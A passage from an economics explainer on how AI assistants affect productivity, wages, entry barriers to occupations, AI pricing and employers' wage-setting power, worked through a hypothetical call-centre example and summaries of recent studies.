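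If people learn to use AI from each other, an employer can act to reduce unequal use. Anand and Idan found that skill in using AI predicted who gained. When they also gave some participants conceptual maps of the subject, results varied less from person to person.

### The same task for everyone

Lichtinger and Hosseini accept that AI narrows gaps when everyone does the same task, but object to drawing conclusions about inequality from this. In real firms, juniors and seniors often do different work. A first-year associate at a law firm drafts memos, while a partner looks after clients and decides on strategy. An experiment in which both write a memo may well show that AI helps the associate more. But AI is also better at drafting memos than at looking after clients, so the associate's work is more at risk than the partner's.

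Another objection is that these experiments give an AI tool to people who already have jobs. A firm might instead give the task to the AI and never advertise the position. The experiments measure the output of workers who have the tool, so they cannot show whether firms would do this.

Suppose the call centre sends its easy cases to novices and its hard ones to experts. A novice using the assistant costs $8.15 per case. If an AI system could resolve the easy cases alone for less, the firm would have reason to stop hiring novices. A trial would still show that the assistant raised novices' output by 30%.

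The first objection is much weaker in jobs where beginners and veterans do the same kind of work, as in much customer support. It also applies less to the trials in which developers did their regular jobs. Juniors and seniors in those trials presumably had different tasks, and the less experienced developers still gained more, although the number of tasks completed is a poor measure of what each was worth.

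AI's effect on hiring is harder to determine. Researchers could randomly assign AI to whole offices or firms and watch whom they hire, but the experiments described so far did not. Lichtinger and Hosseini's hiring data show junior employment falling at firms that adopt AI compared with firms that don't, but the adopters chose to use AI and may differ in other ways.

If the work still requires a person alongside the AI, firms could instead hire more novices, because their cost per case is lower. The experiments help show how large that cost advantage is, but whether a firm needs novices at all depends on what the AI can do alone.

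### Does the worker or the tool hold the skill?

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. Participants worked on fractions or reading questions, some of them with GPT-5 in a sidebar. Those with the assistant then lost access to it without warning, and everyone was given three more questions to work on alone.

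| Final three questions | People recruited | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 354 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 667 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 201 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably overstates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but someone weak at fractions could meet that cutoff by copying the AI's answers. In the second experiment, they tested everyone before the AI was available. The difference in problems solved shrank to six percentage points, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

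How people used the AI seems to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of the participants who had AI said they mainly asked it for answers, and this group later solved 65% of the problems without it. Those who asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about as many as people who never had AI. But participants chose how to use it, so other differences between them may explain part of this result.

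In the call centre that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied, by contrast, agents who had used the assistant for months were still faster during outages than before they got it. The two results are compatible. The agents had months to learn and real customers to satisfy, and their bonuses depended on results. Liu and colleagues' participants had about a quarter of an hour and were paid the same however well they did. Their assistant already had the solution to each problem, so they could get it by typing one word. They were also tested straight afterwards, and nobody knows whether the harm would have lasted until the next day.

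The experiment in Argentina, where people did no worse after losing the AI, falls between these two. It paid participants for good results, but its follow-up covered the business problem they had just worked on. Liu and colleagues set new problems, and solving those is harder than remembering an answer. The safest reading is that workers can learn from an assistant if they keep working at the problem themselves, but learn little from copying answers.

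Suppose the novice in the call-centre example moves to a rival firm that has no AI tool. If the novice has fully learned the better methods and can resolve 2.6 cases an hour unaided, the work is worth $31.20 an hour to the rival. If the novice has learned nothing from the tool, the rate falls back to 2.0 cases an hour, worth $24. The difference is $7.20 an hour, or more if months of copying have weakened the novice's old habits. A novice who has learned everything also no longer needs the tool, so the current employer could stop paying the $1.20 fee.

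### When AI alone does better than experts

*Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a study in *Science* in which the company's MAI-DxO system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. Where AI alone is that far ahead, the value of a diagnosis no longer depends on differences in skill between physicians.

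## Prices, demand and the cost of AI

A more productive worker earns the employer more only if customers buy the extra output and its price doesn't fall too far. In the call centre, a novice's hour is worth an extra $6 because the client has more cases to send, still pays $12 for each, and the tool costs only $1.20 an hour. If any of these conditions changes, the novice and the firm may have much less to divide.

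### Faster work and saleable output

In software, much of the gain is lost before it reaches a customer. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who took up an AI coding tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier, and compared the changes in their output. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

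| Weekly output | With AI, as a multiple of output before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human bottlenecks, since someone still has to review the code, merge it and decide when to release it, and AI has sped up those steps much less. They estimate that AI output and human effort are poor substitutes (an elasticity of substitution of 0.25), so even unlimited code would raise releases by only a limited amount. That estimate comes from a very simple model, but the measured difference between growth in commits and growth in releases doesn't depend on it.

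With agents that work alongside the programmer, commits rose by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active quarter. Activity is not the same as skill, but if novices also gain the most, and their extra code has to wait for a senior colleague to review it, then another hour of review becomes more valuable to the employer and another hour of coding less valuable. A tool that narrows the gap in coding could therefore make experience more valuable.

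Even released software may go unused. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. Yet each month's new apps together received no more ratings in their first three months than before, and downloads of new Android apps and Chrome extensions did not rise either. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months grew from about 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether the extra apps are poor or people need longer to find them. Their data also exclude software that companies build for their own use or sell to other businesses.

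Fortune (2026) reported a survey in which nearly 750 executives put their companies' productivity gain from AI in 2025 at 1.8% on average. The gain that researchers calculated from revenue and employment was much smaller. John Graham, one of the researchers, thinks delay explains part of the difference. Lower prices could also contribute, since a firm that makes more but charges less for it may show little extra revenue.

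### When every call centre has the tool

If only one call centre has the tool, it can keep charging $12 a case. Once its rivals have the tool too, any of them can offer the client $11.50 and still earn more from each hour of a novice's work than before. The others must match that price or risk losing the contract, and then one of them offers $11. A long contract delays these price cuts, and a client with few call centres to choose from may never get much of a reduction.

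If the markdown stays at 20% when the price falls, the hourly wage is the number of cases per hour times the price, minus any AI fee, divided by 1.2. At $10 a case, a novice brings in $26 an hour, or $24.80 after the fee, and earns $20.67. An expert brings in $30 and earns $25.

| Price per case | Novice's wage | Expert's wage | Client saves per novice hour | Client saves per expert hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
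| $12 | $25.00 | $30.00 | none | none |
| $11 | $22.83 | $27.50 | $2.60 | $3.00 |
| $10 | $20.67 | $25.00 | $5.20 | $6.00 |
| $9.69 | $20.00 | $24.23 | $6.00 | $6.92 |

At a price of $10, the client gets $5.20 of the novice's $6 gain, the novice gets 67 cents and the firm gets 13 cents. At about $9.69, the client gets the whole gain, and the novice earns the same $20 as before the tool.

Experts do far worse, because they resolve no more cases than before. An hour of novice work and an hour of expert work used to pay a total of $50. At $10 a case, the total is $45.67, even though the novice earns slightly more than before.

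The experience premium is 20% or 21% in every row of the table, whether novices get a $5 raise or nothing at all.

This result depends on the client paying the same price for every case. If the client paid separately for hard cases that novices still could not resolve, the price of those cases might not fall, and experts' pay might not either. A freelancer who sells finished work bears the full price cut because there is no employer to absorb part of it.

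It is difficult to judge from the studies so far how much of the gain has reached customers. The experiments with support agents and developers did not track what customers paid, and Demirer and colleagues counted downloads and ratings, not prices. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, offer some indirect evidence. They surveyed executives at typical US firms and found that gains appear to come mainly from innovation and higher demand, and less from cutting costs. If that is right, many firms have not yet had large cost savings that competition could turn into lower prices. A support tool that saves labour on every case may be an exception.

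### More cases or fewer hours

A lower price can also bring in more work. The *price elasticity of demand* is the percentage by which the quantity customers buy rises when the price falls by one per cent. Suppose again that 100 novices handle 200 cases an hour, and the price falls from $12 to $10. Each novice now resolves 2.6 cases an hour, so the firm still needs all 100 only if the client sends 260 cases an hour.

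| Elasticity of demand | Cases per hour at $10 | Novices needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 77 |
| 0.5 | 219 | 84 |
| 1 | 240 | 92 |
| 1.5 | 263 | 101 |
| 2 | 288 | 111 |

Hours of work grow if the price elasticity of demand is above about 1.4 and shrink if it is below. The dividing line would be 1, the usual textbook figure, if the price fell in full proportion to the rise in output per hour, to $9.23. The AI fee and the small gains of the novice and the firm keep the price above that, so demand has to respond more strongly to keep hours from shrinking.

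Demand is much more elastic for a single call centre than for the whole industry. A firm that undercuts its rivals can win their contracts and hire more staff. When all firms cut prices together, extra work has to come from clients buying more support in total. Clients may not want much more, because the number of cases depends largely on how often their customers run into trouble, though some might extend live support to customers who currently get only a help page.

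US executives seem to expect demand for some of the extra output that AI makes possible. *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier survey in which they predicted that AI would raise productivity by 2.25% over three years and reduce headcount by 1.2%. If productivity means output per worker, that implies about 1% more output. Barrero and colleagues consider the hiring forecasts in their own survey too pessimistic, because executives forecast only for their own firms and so leave out firms that do not exist yet and the extra demand that comes when AI makes people richer.

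Makridis and Johnston's results for US industries are more encouraging for workers, since the sectors more exposed to AI had more output and more employment by 2024. Elastic demand would produce this pattern, but those sectors may have been growing for other reasons.

### What AI suppliers charge

The call centre's fee of $1.20 an hour comes to $2,400 over a 2,000-hour working year, somewhat above the average for US firms. Barrero and colleagues found that firms spent an average of $1,358 per employee on AI in 2025 and expected to spend $2,068 in 2026. More than half expected to spend $200 or less, so a minority of heavy spenders pulls the average up.

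Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, reports even wider differences among customers of Ramp, a company that manages business spending. Ramp's data cover more than 70,000 businesses, according to TechInformed. OpenAI is at the high end, and its *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the AI use of its median researcher at $2,400 a day, as much as the novice's tool costs in a year.

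| | AI spending per employee | Per hour worked |
|---|---|---|
| Median firm on Ramp, October 2026 | $16.32 a month | $0.10 |
| Average US firm, expected for 2026 | $2,068 a year | $1.03 |
| Professional and business services, expected for 2026 | $3,470 a year | $1.74 |
| Top 10% of firms on Ramp, October 2026 | $801 a month | $4.81 |
| Top 1% of firms on Ramp, October 2026 | $10,200 a month | $61 |
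| Median OpenAI researcher | $2,400 a day | $300 |

OpenAI is an extreme case. Its researchers use AI to build AI, and the $2,400 is at list prices, which the company does not pay for its own models. (The hourly figures assume a 2,000-hour year and, for OpenAI, an eight-hour day.)

The averages also measure what suppliers receive imperfectly. They spread the cost over all employees, including those who never use AI, and Barrero and colleagues count hardware, staff training and IT support as well as software. According to a column published by RIETI, a Japanese research institute, subscriptions, services and similar purchases make up 54% of AI spending at US firms with more than 500 employees and 65% at smaller US firms.

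It still seems reasonable to treat the fee as a cost of each hour worked. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, shows that businesses' use of AI is steady through the working week and drops sharply at weekends, like their other card spending. If agents did most of the work without people, businesses' use of AI should be more even across the week.

How much an AI supplier can charge depends on the buyer's alternatives. If a call centre earns $12 a case, a supplier without rivals could charge up to $7.20 an hour. If competition among call centres pushes the price to $10 a case, that limit falls to $6. But the call centre also becomes more dependent on the tool, because a novice without it now brings in $20 an hour, which only just covers the old wage.

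When several suppliers offer similar tools, each has reason to undercut the others, and prices move towards the cost of providing the service. Prices in 2026 fit this pattern. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* tracks the average price businesses pay per million tokens, the small pieces of text suppliers use to measure usage. The average fell 41%, from $1.15 in March to $0.68 in September, after OpenAI and Anthropic cut prices. Some firms had also made cheaper models the default for their staff, which lowers the average even if list prices stay the same. Kharazian found a further 21% fall in the month to November.

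The market is still concentrated. In October, 44.8% of businesses on Ramp paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid SpaceXAI, the fastest-growing challenger. Korinek and Vipra (2025), cited in Jackson and Kanik's *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), argue that economies of scale and scope could push AI markets towards concentration. By contrast, Patience (2026) argues in *Edition 15* of a newsletter on the industry that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit what the big laboratories can charge because customers could switch, even if few do. In Ramp's data, only 6.4% of businesses that spend on AI appeared to use open models, but that low share doesn't settle whether the option to switch limits prices.

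Call centres may be in a better position than software firms. Customer support made up 13.3% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October, up from 0.8% in June, and Kharazian expects this kind of work to run on cheaper, faster models. But call centres often buy an assistant from a seller that uses another company's model, so cheaper tokens help them only if the seller passes on the saving.

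The saving from a lower fee might not stay with the novice or the firm either. If the $1.20 fee fell by 41%, to 71 cents, competing call centres could cut their price to about $9.50 a case while still paying novices $20 and keeping their old margin. The client would then get this saving too.

### Cheap AI as a tool and as a rival

Cheaper AI benefits novices who work with it, as long as employers still need them for the work. Jackson and Kanik model workers whom AI can replace, a group in which they include customer service workers. In their model, an employer can buy either an hour of work or the equivalent amount of AI, so it pays these workers no more than the AI would cost. If AI suppliers compete, the price of AI falls as it becomes more productive, and these workers' wages fall too, even though the economy produces more.

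Suppose an AI system in the call centre could resolve a case alone for $7. A novice with the assistant resolves 2.6 cases an hour and would match that cost only at a wage of $17 an hour, even if the client still paid $12 a case.

In Jackson and Kanik's model, a monopolist charges more for AI and sells less of it than competing firms would. Total output is lower, but fewer workers are displaced, so the wages of replaceable workers fall less. The model assumes that AI does these workers' tasks as well as they do, a stronger assumption than most of the experiments support.

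If the automated case cost $9, a novice with the assistant would be cheaper at any wage below $22.20. But a monopolist that sold both products could also raise the assistant's fee, and each $1 increase in the hourly fee would lower that wage limit by $1.

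## Wages when more people can do the job

So far, the call centre has employed the same novices and experts, and only their speed, the client's price and the AI fee have changed. But a tool that brings beginners close to experts may also turn people the firm would not otherwise have hired into useful agents. If enough of them apply, pay can fall even if the client still pays $12 a case.

*Expertise* is specialised knowledge or training that a task requires and that many people lack. It raises pay in two ways: it makes a worker productive, and it keeps out people who would otherwise compete for the job. That second effect makes it an *entry barrier*, the general term for any requirement, of skill or of law, that keeps people out of an occupation. An AI assistant that supplies expertise raises output and removes scarcity at the same time, so it can push pay in either direction. (It cannot supply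 a licence where the law demands one.)

Taxi drivers who knew the local streets used to have an advantage over most other people with a car, until satellite navigation gave everyone that knowledge. In MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor*, the MIT researcher Neil Thompson describes the result as "lower wages, but many more drivers". Ride-hailing apps spread at about the same time, so navigation was probably not the only cause.

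### Newcomers at the call centre

Suppose that many people near the call centre earn $17 an hour in shops and know nothing about the client's product. Without the tool, one of them would resolve 1.2 cases an hour, worth $14.40, so the firm would lose money by hiring them even at $17. With the tool, the same person resolves 2.4 cases, worth $27.60 after the AI fee. (These numbers are invented too.)

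At $17 an hour, each case a newcomer resolves costs the firm $7.58, including the fee. The cost per case would be the same for a novice who resolves 2.6 cases an hour and earns $18.52 an hour, or for an expert who earns $22.75. The novice used to earn $20 an hour, so a tool that raises the novice's output by 30% could still lower the novice's pay.

The effect on wages depends on how many newcomers there are. If only a handful apply, the firm still needs its novices and can't use the newcomers to hold the novices' pay down. Rival call centres may also bid for the newcomers, who would then earn well over $17. If many people leave the shops, the shops will have to pay more to keep the rest, and the call centre will then have to pay more to attract newcomers. So easier entry can lower pay in one occupation and raise it in another that loses workers.

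### Clerks whose pay went opposite ways

In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) turned this argument into a model and tested it on four decades of US data. In the model, an occupation is a bundle of tasks, and everyone in it has to do all the tasks that machines have not taken over. Tasks are ranked by the expertise they require, and a person can do every task up to their own level and none above it.

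The bundling matters because a firm could otherwise give the hard tasks to a few specialists and the easy ones to anybody. Many tasks are hard to separate. Most professionals file their own travel expenses, for example, since only the traveller knows what the money was for.

When a machine takes over an occupation's hardest tasks, less expert people can move in, so employment rises and pay falls. When it takes over the easy tasks, the model predicts higher pay and fewer workers. In real jobs, people who are weak at the hard tasks can often make up for it by being good at the easy ones, and they lose that chance when the easy tasks disappear. Those who can already do the hard tasks still qualify, and they spend more of the day on work that few others can do.

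Computers took over much of the routine work of both bookkeeping and inventory clerks, but left them with different kinds of work. Bookkeeping clerks mostly lost basic tasks, such as recording transactions, and were left solving problems that take training to understand. For inventory clerks, computers took over some of the more demanding work, such as calculating prices, and left a lot of counting, stocking and weighing.

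| | 1980 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping clerks: real hourly pay | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% |
| Bookkeeping clerks: employment | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −31% |
| Inventory clerks: real hourly pay | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% |
| Inventory clerks: employment | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | +175% |

Inventory clerks started out better paid than the other group but ended up earning far less. Someone who counted only the tasks computers could do would have expected similar results for both.

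A change in demand usually moves pay and employment in the same direction. In both occupations they moved in opposite directions, as we would expect if the number of qualified people had changed. Autor and Thompson acknowledge another possible explanation for the bookkeepers, which is that employers may have needed only a limited amount of bookkeeping, and fewer clerks could do it once each was more productive. That would explain the lost jobs, but not why pay rose.

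Multiplying hourly pay by employment shows roughly how total pay changed in each occupation. The combined hourly pay of all bookkeeping clerks was about 5% lower in 2018 than in 1980. For inventory clerks it was about 2.4 times as high, but nearly three times as many people shared it. Much of the gain from making inventory clerks' work easier seems to have gone to people who previously could not or would not have done it.

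The 13% fall is the difference between average wages 38 years apart, when different people held the job. The average falls when less trained people join, even if nobody already in the job earns less, so the figure doesn't mean that a typical inventory clerk took a 13% pay cut.

### The test on 303 occupations

A pattern in two occupations could be a coincidence, so Autor and Thompson tested the predictions on 303 occupations that together cover US civilian employment. They used the words in official task descriptions to measure how much expertise each task requires. A word counts as expert if it is rare in ordinary English and tends to appear in one specialised field, as many engineering and plumbing terms do. Occupations whose tasks scored higher on this measure paid more.

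They then compared each occupation's tasks in 1977 with its tasks in 2018 to identify which had disappeared, which had stayed and which were new. Because the wording of the descriptions had nearly always changed, they used software that matches them by meaning.

Pay fell, relative to other occupations, where expert tasks had disappeared or inexpert ones had been added, and rose where inexpert tasks had disappeared or expert ones had been added. Employment grew where the required expertise fell and shrank where it rose. Separately, occupations whose total number of tasks increased grew in both pay and employment, as they would if demand for their work had increased.

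One problem with this comparison is that pay might have affected the tasks. An occupation that pays less for some other reason may attract less-trained people, and employers may then simplify the work. So Autor and Thompson also used only the 1977 task lists to predict how each occupation's required expertise would change if all its routine tasks disappeared. Pay later fell in occupations with a predicted loss of expertise and rose in those with a predicted gain. That is much better evidence, although other changes between 1980 and 2018, such as growing imports, could have affected the same occupations.

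The model is less helpful for explaining pay differences within an occupation. In the model, everyone who clears the entry barrier produces the same amount, so there is no gap between novices and experts for a tool to narrow. The model also describes machines that take over tasks completely, whereas the call centre's AI assistant makes the agent's task easier.

### The race between productivity and scarcity

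*Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2026) extends the model to tools that make tasks easier. In their account, the effect on an occupation's pay depends on whether higher productivity pushes it up more than the arrival of newly qualified people pushes it down.

If a tool makes each worker in an occupation 20% more productive and the number of workers grows by 30%, total output rises by 56%. If the price elasticity of demand is 2, customers will buy that much only if the price falls by about 20%. Each worker now produces 1.2 times as much and sells it at 0.8 times the old price, so revenue per worker falls by about 4%. In a competitive labour market, pay falls by the same percentage.

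If the number of workers grows by only 10%, output rises by 32% and the price falls by 13%. Revenue per worker, and therefore pay, rises by about 4%.

In general, with *s* for the price elasticity of demand:

change in log wage = ((*s* − 1) / *s*) × change in log productivity − (1 / *s*) × change in log number of workers

For small changes, a change in the logarithm is nearly the same as a percentage change. In Hosseini and Lichtinger's equation, *s* measures how readily buyers switch between the products of different occupations. For an occupation that is a small part of the economy, this is almost the same as the price elasticity of demand.

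The table applies the equation to a tool that raises productivity by 20%.

| Elasticity of demand | Pay with 10% more workers | Pay with 30% more workers | Growth in workers that leaves pay unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −9% | −23% | 0% |
| 1.57 | +1% | −10% | 11% |
| 2 | +4% | −4% | 20% |
| 5 | +14% | +10% | 107% |

If the elasticity of demand is 1, the price falls as fast as productivity rises, so workers gain nothing from the tool and any newcomer lowers their pay. If it is 5, the workforce could double and pay would still rise slightly.

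The equation uses the number of workers who end up in the occupation. When pay falls, some newly qualified people will stay in their current jobs, which limits the fall. Hosseini and Lichtinger allow for this in a fuller version of the equation. If a 1% pay cut makes 1% of an occupation's workers leave, and 30% more people would do the job at the old wage, then pay in the first example falls by about 2.6% rather than 4%.

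### Which occupations would open up

Hosseini and Lichtinger had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rate the expertise needed for 19,265 tasks in 923 US occupations, both for a person working alone and for a person with a capable AI assistant. With the assistant, the share of tasks rated in the second-highest category, which typically take about a year of training, fell from 30% to 8.4%. The share rated as tasks almost anyone could learn within days rose from 6% to 22.9%.

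They also counted tasks that AI could take over almost entirely, and estimated how many people would have enough expertise for the remaining tasks. In the average occupation, the newly qualified people amount to 11% of the US workforce. Most of them would never apply, since they could do or would prefer other jobs.

AI exposure is a poor guide to how many more people will be able to do a job. AI could automate about 30% of the tasks of both university teaching assistants and aerospace engineers. But the pool of people able to work as teaching assistants grows by nearly 30% of the workforce, while the pool for aerospace engineering hardly grows. AI can take over some of the teaching assistants' harder tasks, such as grading, but for the engineers it mostly handles documentation and records. Also, few people have training just short of an aerospace engineer's.

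The ratings without AI agree well with those of other leading models and with the education and experience that occupations require. Hosseini and Lichtinger acknowledge that the ratings with AI are much harder to check, because they are one AI model's judgement of what people could do using another.

Hosseini and Lichtinger then simulated the whole labour market, letting people move into any occupation for which they qualify. The 90-10 ratio divides the pay of a worker who earns more than 90% of others by the pay of one who earns more than only 10%. The ratios below are calculated from the gaps in log wages that they report.

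| Simulation | Variance of log wages | 90-10 ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0.201 | 3.17 |
| Easier entry only | 0.187 | 2.90 |
| Higher productivity only | 0.253 | 3.88 |
| Both | 0.230 | 3.46 |

Easier entry narrows the pay gaps between occupations, but higher productivity widens them by more, because AI saves the most time in occupations that already pay well.

Easier entry hurts pay most in occupations with middle and upper-middle pay, where many people are close to qualifying. The best-paid occupations lose little because few people come near their requirements, even with AI. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) warn of a similar outcome, in which AI reduces the value of most people's expertise and increases that of a few, but they also think it could open medicine, law and skilled trades to more people.

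Low-paid occupations may gain when other occupations become easier to enter, because some of their workers leave for better jobs. A second version of Hosseini and Lichtinger's model, which includes only easier entry, covers 94 groups of occupations. In its long-run results, the number of lawyers and judges more than doubles and their pay falls by about a sixth. Information and record clerks, the official US category that includes customer service representatives, lose workers on balance, and their pay rises by about 2%. In call centres, the departure of agents may therefore affect pay more than the arrival of shop workers.

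These moves take time. Half of the long-run reduction in inequality arrives within five years and 80% within nine.

### A model with the opposite result

In *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, Althoff and Reichardt (2026) find that AI narrows inequality a lot. In their model, people have five kinds of skill, learn from tasks slightly beyond their ability and pay a cost to change occupation. They estimated the model from the careers and test scores of Americans followed by a survey since 1979. AI can speed up a task for everyone, take it over, or simplify it by lowering the skill needed to do it well.

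With moderate progress in AI, the 90-10 ratio falls by 24% and average wages rise by 28%. The ratio falls by 13% if progress is slow and by 33% if it is rapid. Faster work and automation account for nearly all of the rise in average wages. Inequality falls because AI makes tasks simpler, and it would rise slightly without that effect. Simplification also lowers average wages by about 3%, because people learn less from easier tasks.

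The two models therefore agree that easier tasks narrow pay gaps. They disagree about how much this matters compared with productivity.

The elasticity of demand explains much of the disagreement. Hosseini and Lichtinger set it at 5, and Althoff and Reichardt at 1.57, the midpoint of two published estimates. The wage equation weights productivity *s* − 1 times as heavily as the number of workers, where *s* is the elasticity. That is 4 times as heavily in the first model and 0.57 times in the second. Across occupations, Hosseini and Lichtinger found that the effect of productivity was only slightly larger than that of the number of workers, so a much lower elasticity would probably reverse their result.

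Neither value is clearly better. The lower one has more direct evidence behind it, but buyers can switch more easily between narrow occupations than between broad ones. Hosseini and Lichtinger's main model has about 900 occupations, while Althoff and Reichardt use 93 broad groups. An elasticity well above 1.57 seems reasonable for an occupation as narrow as chat support, since a client can switch to phone support or a better help page.

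The models also assume different things about who becomes more productive. Hosseini and Lichtinger estimate that productivity gains go mainly to well-paid occupations, whereas in Althoff and Reichardt's model the gains are spread fairly evenly.

The two 90-10 ratios measure slightly different things. Hosseini and Lichtinger give everyone in an occupation the same wage, so they leave out the gap between novices and experts that the experiments measured. Althoff and Reichardt include that gap, and in their model simplification narrows it. Their model is therefore closer to the call centre, where the tool helps novices but not experts.

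### The cost of adopting AI

In Althoff and Reichardt's model, average wages rise 28% if everyone uses AI and learning to use it costs nothing. They also ran the model with adoption costs, which they inferred from US surveys of who used AI at work in 2024. Less educated people used AI less than others in the same occupation, which suggests that adoption costs are higher for them. The estimated cost ranges from 22% of a worker's output for the fastest learners to 28% for the slowest.

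With these costs, average wages rise by only 0.3%, while the 90-10 ratio still falls by 15%. Since the average hardly moves, some of the narrowing has to come from lower pay for higher earners.

The 0.3% is probably too pessimistic as a long-run forecast. People may have avoided AI in 2024 because they had not tried it or their employer had not bought it, and the model treats all such avoidance as a lasting loss of output. Althoff and Reichardt expect adoption costs to fall. Still, the result shows that the 28% depends heavily on AI being nearly free to adopt.

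### Employers who keep nothing

Both models assume a perfectly competitive labour market. They can show how the gain divides between workers and customers, or between groups of workers, but the assumption rules out employers keeping any of it.

If the markdown stays constant at 20%, pay is always 80% of marginal revenue product, so the percentage wage changes in the models still apply. If the markdown grew, wages would do worse than the models predict. That could happen because a lower entry barrier makes staff easier to replace. Althoff and Reichardt's model also has no unemployment, so anyone who leaves a shrinking occupation finds work in another.

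### Job adverts since ChatGPT

Some evidence suggests that entry barriers have started to fall. Althoff and Reichardt measured the expertise in US job adverts by counting specialised words, as Autor and Thompson had done with task descriptions. Before 2022, the use of specialised words followed the same trend in occupations that AI could simplify a lot and in those it could not. Since then, it has declined in the first group relative to the second. By early 2026, each additional standard deviation of predicted simplification was associated with a relative decline of 0.4 standard deviations. However, many employers now write adverts with AI, which may have changed the wording more in some occupations than in others.

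Hosseini and Lichtinger also cite de Souza's 2026 study of Brazilian firms, in which AI used in production increased employment of young and low-skilled workers by letting them do complex tasks that used to require expertise.

Althoff and Reichardt's example of radiologists is less convincing. Between 2016 and 2024, radiologists' employment grew faster than average (23.2% against 9.8%) and their pay grew more slowly (30.1% against 36.9%), as the model predicts for an occupation that becomes easier to enter. But radiologists still need a medical licence and years of training, so AI is very unlikely to have let many more people into the occupation.

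Klein Teeselink and Carey (2026) provide the most direct test of pay, using hundreds of millions of job adverts posted in 39 countries before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. According to King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026), wages rose in jobs where AI could do the simpler tasks, such as a human resources specialist's paperwork, and fell where it could do the more specialised ones, as for junior software engineers.

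Other accounts of the same study are more cautious. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) describes the increase as slight over two and a half years. Hosseini and Lichtinger report only that advertised wages did not rise where AI lowered the required expertise, not that they fell. In Singh's interview *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work* (2026), Klein Teeselink calls the evidence early and explains that it compares jobs with the same number of exposed tasks. Pay rose in jobs where the exposed tasks were the easy ones, relative to jobs where they were the hard ones, which could happen without pay falling anywhere.

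Advertised wages are useful here because they should respond to new competition sooner than the pay of people already in a job. But they only show what employers offer new hires, and the study measures exposure to AI rather than actual use.

The number of job adverts fits the theory less well. It fell by 6.1% on average in occupations with many exposed tasks, and by more in countries where the law makes it hard to dismiss people. King's College London suggests that employers there may hesitate to hire while they are unsure whether AI will make the job unnecessary. Newly capable people can't compete for jobs that employers don't advertise, so a hiring freeze would delay the effect of easier entry on pay.

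The consultancy PwC has used Klein Teeselink and Carey's method to classify jobs worldwide. Its *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) estimates that AI lowers the expertise needed in about half of advertised jobs, including those of medical secretaries and IT systems administrators, and raises it in about a quarter. A summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, *2026 AI Global Jobs Barometer* (2026), reports that wage growth has been 42% higher in the jobs that require more expertise than in those that require less. That would be the difference between, say, 4.3% a year and 3%.

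The pay difference runs in the direction Autor and Thompson's model predicts. But the jobs that require more expertise are also growing twice as fast, while the model predicts they should grow more slowly. Rising demand for expert work would explain both, in which case the faster wage growth may have little to do with entry barriers.

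## Employers' power to set wages

In the models of Hosseini and Lichtinger and of Althoff and Reichardt, a firm that paid slightly less than its rivals would lose all its staff, but Equitable Growth's *Wage and employment implications of U.S. labor market monopsony* estimates that only 10% to 20% of workers quit after a 5% pay cut. Because the rest stay, a firm can pay workers less than their marginal revenue product and still have a workforce.

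Economists call employers' power to set wages *monopsony power*. "Monopsony" originally meant a single buyer, such as the only employer in a mining town, but the modern meaning is broader. *Monopsony Makes it Big* (Caldwell, Dube and Naidu, 2026) defines it by how workers respond to pay. It measures this with the *labour supply elasticity to the firm*, the percentage by which a firm's workforce grows when it alone raises pay by 1%. If a 5% pay cut causes 10% to 20% of workers to leave, the elasticity is between 2 and 4. A lower elasticity means the employer has more power to set wages.

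A firm with many competitors can still have the power to set wages, because its workers may not know about other jobs, or may like their colleagues and their short commute. Caldwell and colleagues think that differences between jobs other than pay are probably the main source of this power.

### The most profitable wage

Before the AI tool arrives, a novice at the call centre earns $20 an hour and brings in $24. Suppose the firm has 100 novices and an elasticity of 5. If it raises their pay by 1%, or 20 cents, it pays the novices it already has an extra $20 an hour in total. It also gains five more novices, each worth $4 an hour more than their pay, which is another $20. The cost and the gain are equal, so the firm has no reason to change the wage. (The five newcomers also get the extra 20 cents, but for a very small raise this hardly matters.)

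The same reasoning works for any wage. With *e* for the elasticity, a small raise stops being profitable when

wage = *e* × (marginal revenue product − wage)

which rearranges to

wage = marginal revenue product / (1 + 1/*e*)

The markdown is therefore 1/*e*. An elasticity of 5 means a markdown of 20%, so the novice earns $24 / 1.2 = $20 and the expert $36 / 1.2 = $30.

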